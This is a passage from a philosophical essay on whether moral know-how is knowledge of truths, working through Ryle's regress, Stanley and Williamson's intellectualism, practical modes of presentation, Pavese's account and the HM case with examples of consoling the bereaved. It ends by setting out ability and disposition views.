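The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this argument as a regress. Suppose that whenever someone does something intelligently, on purpose or not, she manifests her knowledge of how to do it. If that knowledge is knowledge of a truth, she must apply the truth to the case, which she can also do intelligently or stupidly. If she applies it intelligently, she manifests more knowledge-how, which is knowledge of another truth that she must apply, and so on.

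Stanley said that people can bring a truth to mind well or badly, but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson thinks this is not how anyone talks, and he is surely right about moral cases, where "It never crossed my mind" is often an admission of fault. But intellectualists have another answer, which depends on an ambiguity in the word "manifest". To say that an action manifests knowledge may mean that the knowledge guides it, or only that the action is evidence of the knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it. Similarly, Nora's thought of Frank at his window may be evidence that she knows how to treat people, even if no knowledge guided her to it. If all intelligent performances manifest knowledge-how only in the second sense, no regress follows.

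That stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why Nora thought of Frank when somebody else who knew the same facts would not have. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tanney makes a similar complaint about theories on which hidden mental processes apply a person's knowledge for her. She thinks these theories don't explain why the processes get things right.

Weatherson claims only that the skill of attending to what matters and ignoring what doesn't is not identical to knowing what matters. He doesn't claim to show that knowledge-how isn't knowledge-that. One of his examples is Alice, who has spent a lot on video equipment that doesn't work. She knows that the money already spent is irrelevant to whether she should replace the equipment, but she can't stop thinking about that money. Nora might likewise know that Frank's rude remark about her hedge last summer has no bearing on whether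 she owes him a lift, and still keep coming back to it. If she does, telling her again that it is irrelevant probably won't help.

### How knowledge explains what people do

On Small's reading, most of this debate misses Ryle's point. Ryle wanted to know what makes an action intelligent, and he rejected the idea that a mere bodily movement, unintelligent in itself, gets its intelligence from a mental cause. Small says that this objection would still apply if the cause were a special state of knowledge-how that had nothing to do with truths. Ryle cared mainly about how knowledge explains what people do, and whether it is knowledge of truths was secondary. Bäckström and Gustafsson also think the regress argument has a broader target than Stanley recognises.

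This reading changes what Stanley's reply achieves. Stanley holds that a person's knowledge of truths guides her actions, and that automatic mechanisms apply that knowledge to the case in front of her. This avoids the regress, but Small argues that it doesn't explain what makes her choice, or the way she carries it out, intelligent. He mentions Harry Frankfurt's example of a person's pupils widening when the light fades. A mechanism widens them for a purpose, but the person doesn't widen them. If a mechanism of that sort picked out the child's fever as the thing for Nora to act on, it is not obvious why she should get credit for it.

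Stanley can reply that Ryle's dispositions are just as automatic. Small answers by drawing on Ryle's contrast between training and drill. A skilled person, unlike a drilled one, adjusts what she is doing as she goes. For example, Nora might begin by telling Frank briskly that she can't come, hear from his voice that he is more upset than he admits, and offer to ring his brother for him. This describes intelligent action well but doesn't explain how she manages it, and an intellectualist may fairly say that he was asked for an explanation that Ryle didn't give either.

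### Three ways to fail

None of these arguments proves that moral know-how is something other than knowledge of truths. But they do give good reason to believe that no list of principles is enough to settle how to apply it, because anyone who adds a principle about how to apply the others has to apply that one too. Everything Nora needs to know on Saturday may still be a truth, but the truths she needs are about this remark and this child, and nobody could have listed them for her on Wednesday.

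An intellectualist might suggest that Nora already knows a huge number of conditional truths, each about what to do in some situation. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic doubts this about activities like raising children, where people have to decide on the spot what to do next and adjust when it goes wrong. He writes, "Experience teaches, but it doesn't yield an algorithm for action." The regress argument doesn't settle whether somebody could in principle write out all the conditionals.

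"Failing to apply a principle" can mean three different things, and the regress arguments are not equally relevant to them.

**Not seeing that the principle applies.** Nora thinks her remark was just friendly chat. Her sister never rings, and she spends Saturday morning in the garden while Frank waits in his coat. If he came round and reminded her of what she had said, she might be horrified and fetch her keys at once. His reminder might supply the only truth she lacked, but he won't be there to point out the next promise she makes without noticing. If this keeps happening, she seems to lack an ability as well.

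Nora may know that she made a promise but not see what the principle requires. When her sister rings, she might decide that she must keep her promise, and drive Frank to his brother's. Or she might rightly go to her sister, but not ring Frank because she supposes that the emergency has cancelled everything she owed him. In the second case she could use another principle, such as that people who have to break a promise should say so as soon as they can. She would then have to judge how soon that is, with a sick child in the back of the car.

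Nora knows that she promised to come at ten and that it is ten now. There is no emergency, but she stays in bed. She has no trouble working out how to apply the principle that she should keep her promises, since all she has to do is get up. Ryle's regress gives no reason to think that she lacks either knowledge of a moral truth or the skill to apply it.

Even the person concerned may struggle to tell which of these has happened. If Nora doesn't feel like driving anywhere on Saturday, she will find it much easier to believe that she was only being friendly.

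## The intellectualist account of knowing how to behave

Even if every version of Ryle's regress argument fails, intellectualists still need a reason to believe that knowledge-how is knowledge of truths. Stanley and Williamson offered one in *Knowing How* (2001), based on the grammar of sentences such as "Ann knows how to behave at a funeral". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps.

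1. In "Ann knows how to behave at a funeral", the words after "knows" form a question, as they do in "Ann knows where to sit" and "Ann knows whom to thank".
2. Someone knows the answer to a question when she knows a true proposition that answers it. Ann knows where to sit if she knows, for example, that the third row is the place for her to sit.
3. "How to" works in the same way. Ann knows how to do something when she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it.

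The claim about questions and answers is the standard view in linguistics. Snowdon (2003), in *Knowing How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered*, explains why it is useful to say that someone knows the answer to a question without stating the answer. A mourner who doesn't know who the man by the door is can still say that Ann knows who he is, but he can't sensibly say that Ann knows the man is the widow's brother and that he himself doesn't.

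Snowdon adds that Ryle's followers already explain knowing who, where, when and whether as knowledge of truths, which leaves "knows how to" as the one exception. He finds this uncomfortable but not incredible. That seems right, since languages are full of exceptions. The grammar is a reason to look for a truth that Ann knows, but it doesn't prove there is one.

A question can have several true answers, and the context affects which of them a person must know. Someone with one good recipe knows how to make pasta, although there are many others. But in a quiz that asks for the month, a contestant who knows only that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 doesn't know when it took place. Stanley and Williamson allow for this in their truth conditions, which Cath, in *Knowing How Without Knowing That*, restates. "S knows how to F" is true in a context if and only if there is some way *w* for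 S to F, relevant in that context, such that:

(a) S knows that *w* is a way for S to F, and

(b) S entertains that proposition under a practical mode of presentation.

Condition (b) is meant to exclude people like the beginner who knows, of the way a swimmer is moving, that he could swim that way too.

Condition (a) requires that there be some way of behaving at a funeral that Ann knows to be a way for her to behave at one. This is far too easy to satisfy. Ann surely knows that she could behave at a funeral by playing a game on her phone during the eulogy, but nobody would say that she therefore knows how to behave.

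### How one could behave and how one should

In "Ann knows how to behave", the phrase "how to behave" could concern Ann's behaviour or people's in general, and how they could behave or how they should. On the standard account, ordinary know-how is knowledge of how one could do something oneself. This makes sense for swimming, since someone who says that Marie knows how to swim isn't usually talking about how she ought to swim. But when people say that Mary knows what to do in an emergency, they mean that she knows what she should do.

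There are two ways to repair the account of Ann. One is to take "behave" to mean "behave well", as when a father tells his children to behave. Ann then knows, of some way of acting, that it is a way in which she could behave well at a funeral. The other is to adopt the "should" reading, on which she knows, of some way of acting, that it is how she should behave there. Either way, she knows an evaluative truth, not just a truth about what is in her power.

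Knowing one way to behave well at a funeral isn't enough to know how to behave at funerals. Ann may know that she could stand quietly at the back and leave before the tea, but not know what to do if the widow asks her to read a poem. An intellectualist can say that the context calls for knowing more than one way, or that the relevant way includes what to do if somebody makes a request. Both answers are reasonable, but they make what Ann knows much more complicated than a recipe for pasta.

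The "should" reading is natural in ethics because people with moral problems often want to know what they should do rather than how to do it. A swimmer who wants to know how to turn at the end of the pool has already decided to turn and is looking for a technique. When Nora's sister rang about her sick child, Nora had a car and a telephone and knew how to use both, but she needed to know whether to keep her promise to Frank. A man who asks how to treat a friend who has lied to him may likewise be wondering whether the friend deserves another chance.

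On this reading, moral know-how is knowledge of an ought-truth, a truth about what someone ought to do. That makes funerals a poor example for Ryle. Snowdon observes that someone who knows when to bow at a ceremony knows a truth about the right moment to do so. He also imagines Susan, who has spent her life in the royal household and knows that one addresses the queen as "Ma'am", to rhyme with "spam". Someone can think that knowing how to swim is an ability and still agree that Susan knows a truth.

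But this kind of knowledge may not be practical in the sense that interested Ryle. Snowdon points out that knowledge can be practical because it is about a practice, much as knowledge of the date of Hastings is about medieval history. Such knowledge need not be a capacity to do anything. The clumsy hospital visitor knows how she should behave, but Ryle would call this academic knowledge and say that she still doesn't know how to behave.

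Intellectualists can answer that a good visitor knows truths of both kinds. She knows that she should let the patient talk about his fear, and she knows a way she herself could get him to do so. The clumsy visitor knows only that she should. This seems better than either reading alone, and it explains how Clara could see that somebody had to tell Tom about his novel but still blurt it out. It leaves a good deal unexplained, because someone may know both truths and do nothing.

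"Should" can also refer to mere convention. A pickpocket who works at funerals may know better than most mourners how one is supposed to dress, stand and speak. He knows what people expect, but he may have no view about whether he owes the family any respect. "He knows how to behave" could be true of him, but it would be odd to call this moral knowledge.

### Languages without the question word

Perhaps the most serious objection to the grammatical argument is that it relies on English. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a French speaker can say "Marie sait nager" and an Italian "Maria sa nuotare", which both literally mean that she knows to swim. Stanley replies that these sentences contain an unpronounced question word. That reply doesn't help with Russian, whose verb *umet'*, used for knowing how to do something, never takes a question or a that-clause. Russian speakers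 can use the verb for knowing an answer to say that John knows how to play the piano, and *umet'* to say that he doesn't, without contradicting themselves. Some philosophers conclude that the English phrase "knows how" covers two different states.

An intellectualist can say that the Russian sentence means that John knows how people play the piano but not how he himself could, in which case both parts could be about knowing truths. She may also argue that if a sentence with *umet'* correctly translates "John knows how to play", the two must be true in the same circumstances, so the analysis of the English applies to the Russian. But translation doesn't show which language to start from, so an opponent can argue that if the Russian sentence ascribes an ability, the English sentence does too.

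Moral talk doesn't help much either. In French, "elle sait se tenir" has no question word and usually praises someone's conduct, while "elle sait comment se tenir" more readily suggests that she knows what people expect of her. This contrast seems to support Ryle, but English speakers also say "Ben knows to take his hat off in church", meaning roughly that Ben knows he should. So a sentence without a question word may still ascribe knowledge of a truth.

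### Knowing right from wrong by degrees

Ryle objected in *The Concept of Mind* that people can partly know how to do something but can't partly know a truth. He added that teachers instill procedures gradually but convey truths fairly suddenly. Knowing right from wrong also seems to come in degrees. A four-year-old may know that it is wrong to hit her brother but not that she can wrong him by laughing at his drawing. At ten she knows both but still can't tell when teasing has gone too far.

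The philosopher Carlotta Pavese replies that knowing the answer to other kinds of question also comes in degrees. Someone can partly know who came to a party by knowing that some of the guests were there, and one person may know a better answer than another. Likewise, someone could partly know how to treat people by knowing some of the relevant truths. This fits the four-year-old, who seems to learn that more and more things are wrong. The objection is therefore weaker in ethics than in swimming, where progress looks less like learning facts.

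Some moral progress, though, is more like learning to swim. At his twentieth funeral, an undertaker's assistant may learn nothing he could report, yet he may stand at a better distance from the family and not interrupt their silences. Pavese can reply that the assistant has gradually learnt more of a practical answer to the question of how to behave. Whether this is a good reply depends on what makes an answer practical.

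John Bengson and Marc Moffett compare knowledge-how with knowing Paris, which one person can know better than another. In their view, someone who knows how to do something knows a way of doing it, much as one knows a city, and also has a correct and complete conception of that way. They imagine a swimmer from the tropics who is familiar with the swimming motions that would get him out of an avalanche, but doesn't know how to escape an avalanche because he has no conception of snow. The undertaker's assistant could know his way of standing by a grave better each year, but on this view he must also have some idea of what a funeral is.

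### Good advice from a bad book

Most philosophers think a belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck, even if the person has good reasons for it. Cath uses this to argue that someone can know how to do something without knowing the corresponding truth.

His character Charlie wants to change a light bulb but has never seen the end of one, or the inside of a light fitting. He finds clear and correct instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The disgruntled author had filled the guide with misleading instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced this one entry, in Charlie's copy only, with random text that happened to be right.

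Charlie's belief that this is a way for him to change a light bulb is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. But Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change one. Someone who read the same words in an honest book would certainly know how, and it is hard to see why Charlie's luck should make a difference.

An intellectualist could deny that Charlie knows how. Stanley and Williamson say there is a good sense in which a similar character, Bob, doesn't know how to fly. Bob learns in a simulator from an impostor who means to give bad advice but, through incompetence, gives good advice. The impostor has also fitted a randomising device, which by chance changes nothing. Cath replies that Stanley and Williamson also believe that anyone who can do something intentionally knows how to do it. Bob passes the course with excellent results and seems perfectly able to fly intentionally, so they can't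 consistently deny that he knows how.

Another of Stanley's replies relies on an example from John Hawthorne. A teacher gives each child in a class a note with the name of a city, and only one note has "Vienna" on it. It seems true that one child now knows what the capital of Austria is, although the child is right by luck. If people talk this way about knowing answers in general, Charlie's case is not special. But the grammatical argument was supposed to show that knowing an answer is ordinary knowledge of a truth, which luck is supposed to rule out. J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd ran an experiment on what people say about such cases, with mixed results.

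One can construct a moral version of Charlie's case. Leo has never been to a funeral, and his colleague's daughter has died. He consults a guide to manners whose author hated people and filled it with hurtful advice, but a printing error has put good advice on the page about funerals. Leo follows its advice to use the girl's name, not to try to explain her death, and to offer the family something definite, such as a lift for her grandparents. The parents are grateful.

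Leo seems to know how to comfort the parents, just as Charlie knows how to change a bulb. It is less clear that Leo knows how he should behave, because if the printer had spoilt a different page, he would have trusted some cruel advice just as confidently. If both verdicts are right, luck can rule out knowledge of an ought-truth and leave know-how intact, which suggests that the two are different.

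The verdicts about Leo are less secure than those about Charlie. The editors of the volume containing Cath's paper suggested to him that Charlie might be able to tell, by using his imagination, that the instructions would work. Cath blocked this by specifying that Charlie had never seen the relevant parts of a bulb or fitting. A similar fix is much harder for Leo. Once he reads that he shouldn't try to explain the death, he can probably see why, and then his belief no longer depends on the book. If he can't see why, it is doubtful that he knows how to behave, because he might insist on using the girl's name to a father who has just begged people not to. The example works best for pure conventions, such as which side of the aisle is for the family, because they have no underlying reason for Leo to work out.

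Another of Cath's characters, Jodie, learns to juggle on Saturday. On Sunday a device that almost never makes mistakes wrongly indicates that her memory of the lesson is false and that the method she remembers doesn't work. She stops believing that the method is a way for her to juggle, but Cath thinks she still knows how. Similarly, Ann might read a persuasive book arguing that company only prolongs grief. She would no longer know that she should sit with the widow, because she would no longer believe it, but she might be as good at sitting with her as ever.

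### Whether grammar is a guide to the mind

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) objects that Stanley and Williamson rely on what it seems correct to say about simple examples, a method he calls "good old-fashioned Oxford philosophy". He thinks language can be misleading about the mind. For example, it seems fine to say that Hannah breathes while she sleeps, as if breathing were something she does, like singing, but in his view breathing is only marginally something she does.

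Noë also distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing how it is done. He accepts that knowing how it is done is knowledge of truths, but thinks that knowing how to do it is an ability. The clumsy hospital visitor, for example, knows how visiting is done. But the distinction can't be used against intellectualists without further argument, because they can say that she knows how people in general visit the sick but not how she herself could.

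Intellectualists also have a reply to the charge about method. Treating belief as an attitude to a proposition can fit both psychology and the grammar of sentences like "She believes that it will rain." Ideally, a theory of knowledge-how would also fit both. According to a passage quoted in *We Will Figure It Out*, Stanley is concerned with the everyday notion of know-how that people use to explain each other's actions. What people say is relevant to understanding that notion.

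This defence is fair, but it makes the conclusion less useful for moral education. Somebody who wants to improve the hospital visitor needs to know whether a belief, a habit of attention or something else in her would have to change. English grammar is unlikely to settle that, even if the grammatical argument correctly identifies what people mean when they say that Ann knows how to behave.

### Knowing the means to what one does

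Intellectualists also have an argument that doesn't depend on grammar. Its first premise, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts, is that if someone does something intentionally, she knows how to do it. The second is that doing something intentionally requires knowing some means of doing it. John Gibbons supports this second premise with the case of a man who defuses a bomb by happening to pick the right wire. The man doesn't defuse it intentionally, and the obvious explanation is that he doesn't know which wire to cut.

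Suppose Ann intentionally comforts a widow by sitting beside her. Ann then knows how to comfort the widow, and she knows that sitting beside her is a means of doing so. Intellectualists say she has both kinds of knowledge because knowing how to do something consists, at least partly, in knowing the means of doing it.

Kieran Setiya describes a man who has recovered from a paralysing injury but doesn't believe he has. He can intend to clench his fist, and clench it, without believing he will succeed. Pavese answers that the man may be confident enough for his confidence to count as knowledge. This answer is a little strained, though few moral actions are as simple as clenching a fist. Charlie's case is a greater threat to the argument, because he presumably changes the bulb intentionally although he is right about the means only by luck. If so, intentional action may require only a true belief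 about the means, and the argument no longer shows that it requires knowledge.

Even if both premises are true, knowing-how might explain knowing-that, rather than the reverse. Ryle could say that Ann knows that sitting down will comfort the widow because she knows how to comfort people, and so knows how to find out what this widow needs.

The argument applies equally to cruelty. The hospital visitor who wants to hurt the patient knows that mentioning the test results will do it, and he mentions them intentionally. He knows the means as well as a kind visitor does. A small girl, by contrast, may hug her grandmother at the funeral because she knows that a hug will comfort her, without having any view about whether she ought to.

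## Practical modes of presentation

A beginner at a swimming pool may learn a truth about how she could swim and still drown. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, calls this the sufficiency problem. Whatever truth an intellectualist picks, it seems that someone could know it without knowing how to swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about a player who may know that he should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score a goal.

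In a moral example, Mr Ellis's wife has just died on a hospital ward. A nurse called Teresa moves a chair so that she can sit beside him, says that she is sorry, and then says nothing for several minutes. He tells her that he should have called an ambulance on Sunday. Teresa doesn't contradict him. She asks what his wife was like that day, and he describes her making soup and complaining about the radio. Teresa waits until then to tell him that nobody could have known from this how ill his wife was. He cries, and after a while he asks whether he can see her again.

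Martin, a student nurse, watches all this. The ward sister tells him that this is a way he could console someone too. She is right, and he believes her. The next week he sits with a man whose brother has died. He puts the chair in the correct place and waits, but so visibly that the man apologises for keeping him. When the man blames himself, Martin immediately asks what his brother was like on the last day, but the man doesn't know because his brother died alone.

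An intellectualist might object that Martin doesn't know the relevant truth, because he has seen only one performance, and a way of consoling people must involve more than asking about Sunday. This is fair, but Martin could watch Teresa for a month, with furious and talkative people as well as silent ones. He might then know, of everything he had seen her do, that it was a way for him to console people, and still be hopeless at it.

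### One fact, two ways of thinking

Stanley and Williamson answer that someone like Martin knows the right truth but doesn't think of it in the right way. They compare his problem to one about first-person thought, which Glick illustrates with an example from John Perry. Perry is leaving a trail of sugar through a supermarket. He knows that the person making the mess has a leaking bag, but he doesn't realise that he is that person. When he does, he will stop and see to the bag.

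On one view of propositions, Perry believed the same proposition all along, because it was about the same man and the same bag. Its mode of presentation changed, which is roughly the way he thought about the man. Such a change can matter morally. Someone at a meeting may think that whoever keeps interrupting the new colleague ought to stop, but go on interrupting her until he realises he is the one doing it.

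According to Stanley and Williamson, thinking of a person as oneself involves being disposed to act in certain ways on what one learns about that person. They say that thinking of a way of acting under a practical mode of presentation similarly involves complex dispositions. Teresa and Martin may therefore know the same fact about her way of consoling people, though only Teresa thinks of it practically.

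Perry stops because he doesn't want sugar all over the floor. A shopper who didn't care could realise that he was making a mess and walk on. If practical modes work in the same way as Perry's realisation, they may explain how Teresa manages to console people when she wants to, but not why she wants to.

### Whether this solves the problem

Stephen Schiffer complained that "we are not given the slightest clue" what practical modes of presentation are like. Glick thinks this is slightly unfair, since Stanley and Williamson do say that these modes are ways of thinking and that they come with dispositions. But he doesn't think either clue helps much.

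Perry would know what to do if he thought of the messy shopper as himself. Glick contrasts him with Fred, who can't wiggle his ears. Somebody reliable shows Fred a way for him to wiggle them, but he still doesn't know how. It is hard to believe that he would know if he thought about that way a little differently.

This objection is weaker against Martin. An experienced nurse might well tell him that he is thinking about consolation in the wrong way, as a procedure for stopping people from crying. He might improve as soon as he took this advice, but he could accept it completely and still speak too soon.

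Glick objects to the clue about dispositions by comparing two people in their eighties. One is a former ski jumper, now in a wheelchair, who remembers everything she knew about the sport. The other has read a great deal about ski jumping but has never skied. Neither can do a triple back flip. If she still knows how to do one and he doesn't, she must have some disposition that he lacks, and it is hard to see what it could be.

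There is a plausible answer in the moral case. If a stroke left Teresa unable to speak or move, she would still notice when a visitor interrupted a widower too early. Somebody who had only read about grief might not. But an anti-intellectualist will say that noticing this is an ability, and that Teresa has kept part of her know-how because she has kept part of her ability.

John Koethe objected that practical modes of presentation tacitly reintroduce knowledge-how. Suppose Martin could think practically of Teresa's way of consoling people without knowing how to carry it out. According to Stanley and Williamson, he would then know how to console people. But he might be unable to console anyone even if nothing prevented him, and Stanley and Williamson seem to accept that a person who knows how to do something can do it unless something prevents him. So thinking of a way practically must include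 knowing how to carry it out, and the account then explains knowing how to console someone by appealing to another piece of knowledge-how.

Stanley and Williamson could reply that they don't need to define knowledge-how in other terms, since an assassination is a kind of killing even if nobody can define assassination as killing plus something else. Glick answers that this doesn't show that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Anyone who regrets shouting at his son believes that he shouted at him, but regret may require a belief without being a kind of belief. Teresa's know-how might similarly require her to know some truths without itself being knowledge of a truth.

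They could instead deny that people who know how to do something can do it when nothing prevents them. This would answer Koethe but make it even less clear what practical modes contribute to successful action.

Stanley later suggested that intellectualists might not need practical modes of presentation. When the ward sister says that Martin could console someone in Teresa's way, she means that he could do it after some training. Perhaps knowing how to do it requires knowing a different truth, about what he could do in his present physical state.

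The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a case it credits to Glick. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. Somebody shows her a recording of her swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She now knows the truth that Stanley's suggestion requires, but she would drown if thrown into a pool. Similarly, after a head injury Teresa might watch a recording of her evening with Mr Ellis, learn that she is physically capable of doing what she did, and still not know what to say to the next man.

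One may wonder in what sense Mary is still able to swim. But if the case works, it counts against Stanley's substitute, and an intellectualist has to go back to practical modes of presentation and say that Mary no longer thinks of her way of swimming practically. The intellectualist then needs to explain what it means to think of a way of swimming practically.

### Practical senses

Pavese offers an explanation in *Practical Senses* (2015). She starts from Frege's theory that expressions have senses, which are ways of determining what the expressions refer to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but determine it in different ways. Pavese argues that programs provide examples of practical senses.

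Suppose two machines have to calculate four times three. One can multiply, so its program needs only one instruction. The other can only add, so its program starts with four and adds four twice. Both programs give the same result, but each uses only operations its machine can perform. On Pavese's view, someone thinks of a task practically when she thinks of it as broken down into steps she is able to take, combined in ways she is able to combine them. It follows that she has the ability to perform the task.

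The basic steps can change with practice. Pavese (2020), in *Practical Representation*, compares the system that controls our movements to an electronic keyboard. One keyboard requires four key presses to play four notes, while another has a button that plays all four. Psychologists call a similar process in people "chunking", in which a series of movements becomes a single step.

Pavese finds evidence for practical ways of thinking in ideomotor apraxia, a disorder not caused by paralysis or muscle weakness. Patients can explain how to do something, such as brush their teeth, but can't act it out when asked. A patient may be unable to pick up a telephone on request and yet pick it up when it rings. According to Pavese, these patients can't think of the task practically, so the commands to their muscles don't match what they intend to do.

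The clumsy hospital visitor can also explain something she can't do, but there is no reason to suppose her muscles get the wrong commands. She puts her hand on the patient's arm exactly as she intends, but at a moment when he wants to be left alone.

Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, doubt that Fregean senses can help explain behaviour, because senses are abstract and so can't cause anything. Two people might represent a task differently because of physical or functional differences between them, and scientists could describe those differences without mentioning senses. This is an objection to Pavese's theory of meaning more than to her idea that people break tasks down into steps they can already take, which is the idea that matters for Martin.

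### A program for consoling someone

Teresa's program for consoling a bereaved man might look roughly like this.

1. Find out whether he wants company. If he doesn't, tell him where you will be, and go.
2. If he does, sit beside him and say that you are sorry.
3. Wait until he is ready to talk.
4. If he blames himself, ask him about it before you disagree.
5. When he can take it in, tell him the truth, in a tone that doesn't sound like a correction.
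6. Leave when he has had enough.

Martin could memorize this, but he can't follow the instruction to wait until a man is ready to talk, because he can't tell when that is. The instruction is as useless to him as "multiply" is to a machine that can only add. This diagnosis is much better than saying that he isn't thinking about Teresa's way in the right way, because it identifies what he can't do and suggests that somebody should break the difficult steps into easier ones.

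For example, Teresa could tell Martin to wait until the man looks up, which Martin can do. But the man may look up because a trolley has gone past, or because he hopes Martin will leave. She could add instructions about trolleys and about how people look when they want to be alone, but Martin would still need to recognise that look. If the program always ends with steps that require him to judge what this man needs, it explains one piece of moral know-how by means of others.

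Pavese can reply that every program has to end in something the system can simply do, and that explaining a complicated ability by simpler ones is not circular. Noticing that someone is distressed, pausing, and speaking more softly are all fairly simple. They don't seem to be moral know-how either, since a swindler who preys on widowers may be excellent at them. Chunking also helps, because it turns several steps into one. When Teresa was twenty-two, she may have silently counted to ten before she spoke, but now she just waits for the right moment.

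This story is plausible for her tone of voice and some of her timing, but less so for her decision to tell Mr Ellis the truth at that moment. She had to consider whether he could bear to hear it, whether he wanted to, and whether it would be wrong to let him go home blaming himself. Perhaps she once did this by combining simpler steps that had nothing to do with morality, but it is hard to say what they would have been.

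If judging such things is one of Teresa's basic operations, then part of her moral know-how is an ability that the program presupposes. An intellectualist could say that this ability is also knowledge of a truth, which Teresa thinks of practically, but then that knowledge needs a program of its own. The intellectualist could instead deny that the ability is knowledge-how, but then the most important part of knowing how to console someone would not be knowledge-how. Neither answer is attractive, so the best hope for Pavese's account in ethics is that moral judgement breaks down into simpler operations. The comparison with arithmetic gives no reason to expect this.

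### Knowledge that people can't put into words

When Martin asks Teresa how she knew when to speak, she says that you just have to be with the person. Some philosophers think such answers refute intellectualism. They argue that people can put their knowledge of truths into words, but people who know how to do something often can't say how they do it.

One reply is that explaining how to do something is a separate accomplishment from doing it. Ryle himself believed that a good adviser needs techniques that a well-behaved person may lack. Another reply is that people can sometimes express what they know only by pointing or showing. Stanley's boxer, who acts out his way of fighting, is an extreme example, but somebody who looks at two boys on a wall and says "That is going to be trouble" also relies on what is in front of him. Teresa could lower her voice and tell Martin that she does it like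 this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, a person may carry out only part of a way of doing something on any one occasion. Teresa's demonstration in the corridor would show Martin her tone but not what she would do if he were furious with her.

Pavese's account suggests why people find it hard to explain their skills. She says that once the motor system has merged several steps into one, it can no longer produce the same sequence one step at a time. If something similar has happened to Teresa's pauses, she may be unable to break them into steps for Martin.

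Requiring people to be able to state what they know also seems too strict for small children. A two-year-old who brings her blanket to her crying brother may know how to comfort him, even though she couldn't explain how. Intellectualists answer that people just as readily say that a baby knows her mother is there, or that a dog knows its owner is coming home. If these claims are literally true, knowing a truth doesn't require being able to state it.

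These replies defeat the objection, but they make intellectualism less exciting, because a truth that Teresa can convey only by lowering her voice is hard to pass on or argue about.

### The man who learned to trace a star

In 1953 surgeons treated the epilepsy of a man known as HM by removing parts of both sides of his brain. Afterwards he couldn't form lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he had nevertheless learned to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing the star, his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. He improved over ten trials.

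Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which stores facts and events, from procedural memory, which stores skills. Some philosophers use this distinction to argue against intellectualism.

1. Declarative and procedural memory are separate systems.
2. Knowledge of how to perform bodily tasks belongs entirely to the procedural system.
3. Knowledge of truths belongs entirely to the declarative system.
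4. So some knowledge-how doesn't require knowledge of truths.

Stanley at first rejected the third claim. He suggested that procedural memory might contain its own truths about ways of doing things. Schwartz and Drayson reply that this suggestion shows only that intellectualism is consistent with the science. They say Stanley needs to show that truths help explain how procedural memory works, and he doesn't try to.

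In 2013 Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer rejected the second claim instead. They pointed out that HM received verbal instructions every time and used them. In their view, his skill combined knowledge of what to do with a precision of movement that improves with practice and isn't knowledge.

Schwartz and Drayson accept that HM used the instructions, since his short-term memory was good enough to repeat six or seven digits. But Stanley and Krakauer also say that skill normally draws on a growing store of knowledge about the task, and HM couldn't have been adding to such a store. This seems right, because although HM may have needed to know a truth to start tracing, he needed it as much on the first trial as on the tenth, so it doesn't explain why he got better.

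Pavese agrees that HM needed the instructions, but she also explains what improved. The motor system represents tasks practically, by breaking them down into basic commands, and she considers this a primitive version of what intellectualists mean by a practical mode of presentation. Commands aren't true or false, which raises the question of how one can be part of knowing a truth. Pavese answers that a command to the muscles can still be correct or incorrect, depending on whether it matches what the person intends to do. Being correct or incorrect in this way may be enough for a command to count as a representation, though not obviously as knowledge.

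We can learn very little about consolation from HM's learning to trace a star. A visitor with his amnesia might gradually get better at keeping still and speaking softly, without remembering any of his visits. But before each visit somebody would have to tell him that the wife of the man he was visiting had died. Ryle could agree that the visitor needs to know this, yet deny that knowing it is any part of knowing how to console someone.

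### How close this comes to the ability view

Intellectualists used to insist that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms, they said, still knows how to play. Their opponents answered that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the means to use it. Pavese now accepts that knowledge-how and ability go together, and she tries to explain why. As Glick points out, an intellectualist who accepts this might not need practical modes. She could say that knowing how to console someone is knowing that one is able to do it in a certain way. Martin lacks this ability, so he can't know that he has it. Mary is a problem for this suggestion, though, if she is still able to swim.

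Both sides can therefore agree that Martin needs practice and that lectures won't be enough. They still disagree about the order of explanation. Someone who is good with a hammer can think, while using it, that it goes like this. Glick asks whether she knows how to use the hammer because she can think this, or can think this because she already knows how. Intellectualists need the first answer, and he finds no argument for it. The second seems more natural in Teresa's case, since she can think of her way of waiting as "like this" because years on the ward have taught her how to wait.

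The two views come closer still if knowing how can consist in being disposed to find out what to do. In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Pavese considers the remark that Mary knows how to deal with kids. This may be true even if Mary has no general answer about how to deal with them, because it may mean that she is disposed to find out what to do with each child. Likewise, Teresa may not have known on her way to work what to say to Mr Ellis, but have been able to find out once she was sitting beside him. This is a believable account of moral know-how, but it makes know-how a disposition to acquire knowledge of truths rather than knowledge of truths that she already has.

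The ability view has its own difficulty with people like Susie, who could annoy Joe without knowing how. Pavese imagines somebody who reliably makes babies stop crying but has no idea whether or how he is doing it. She calls this a knack. Anti-intellectualists who agree that it isn't knowledge-how need to explain what he lacks.

Practical modes of presentation do not distinguish Teresa from the swindler either. He may think of her way of consoling people as practically as she does, and he may be better at it, because he has studied each widower for weeks.

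## Moral know-how as an ability or a disposition

Teresa and a swindler who preys on widowers can both sit beside a grieving man, wait for the right moment and say something that helps him. Teresa does this whenever somebody on her ward needs it, but the swindler does it only when he expects to profit. Anyone who thinks that moral know-how is an ability or a disposition, rather than knowledge of a truth, has to decide whether the swindler has it. There are three main views on this.

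1. The ability view: a person knows how to behave well if and only if she is able to behave well.
2. The intentional-ability view: a person knows how to behave well if and only if she is able to behave well intentionally.
3. The disposition view: a person knows how to behave well if and only if she is disposed to behave well when the occasion calls for it.

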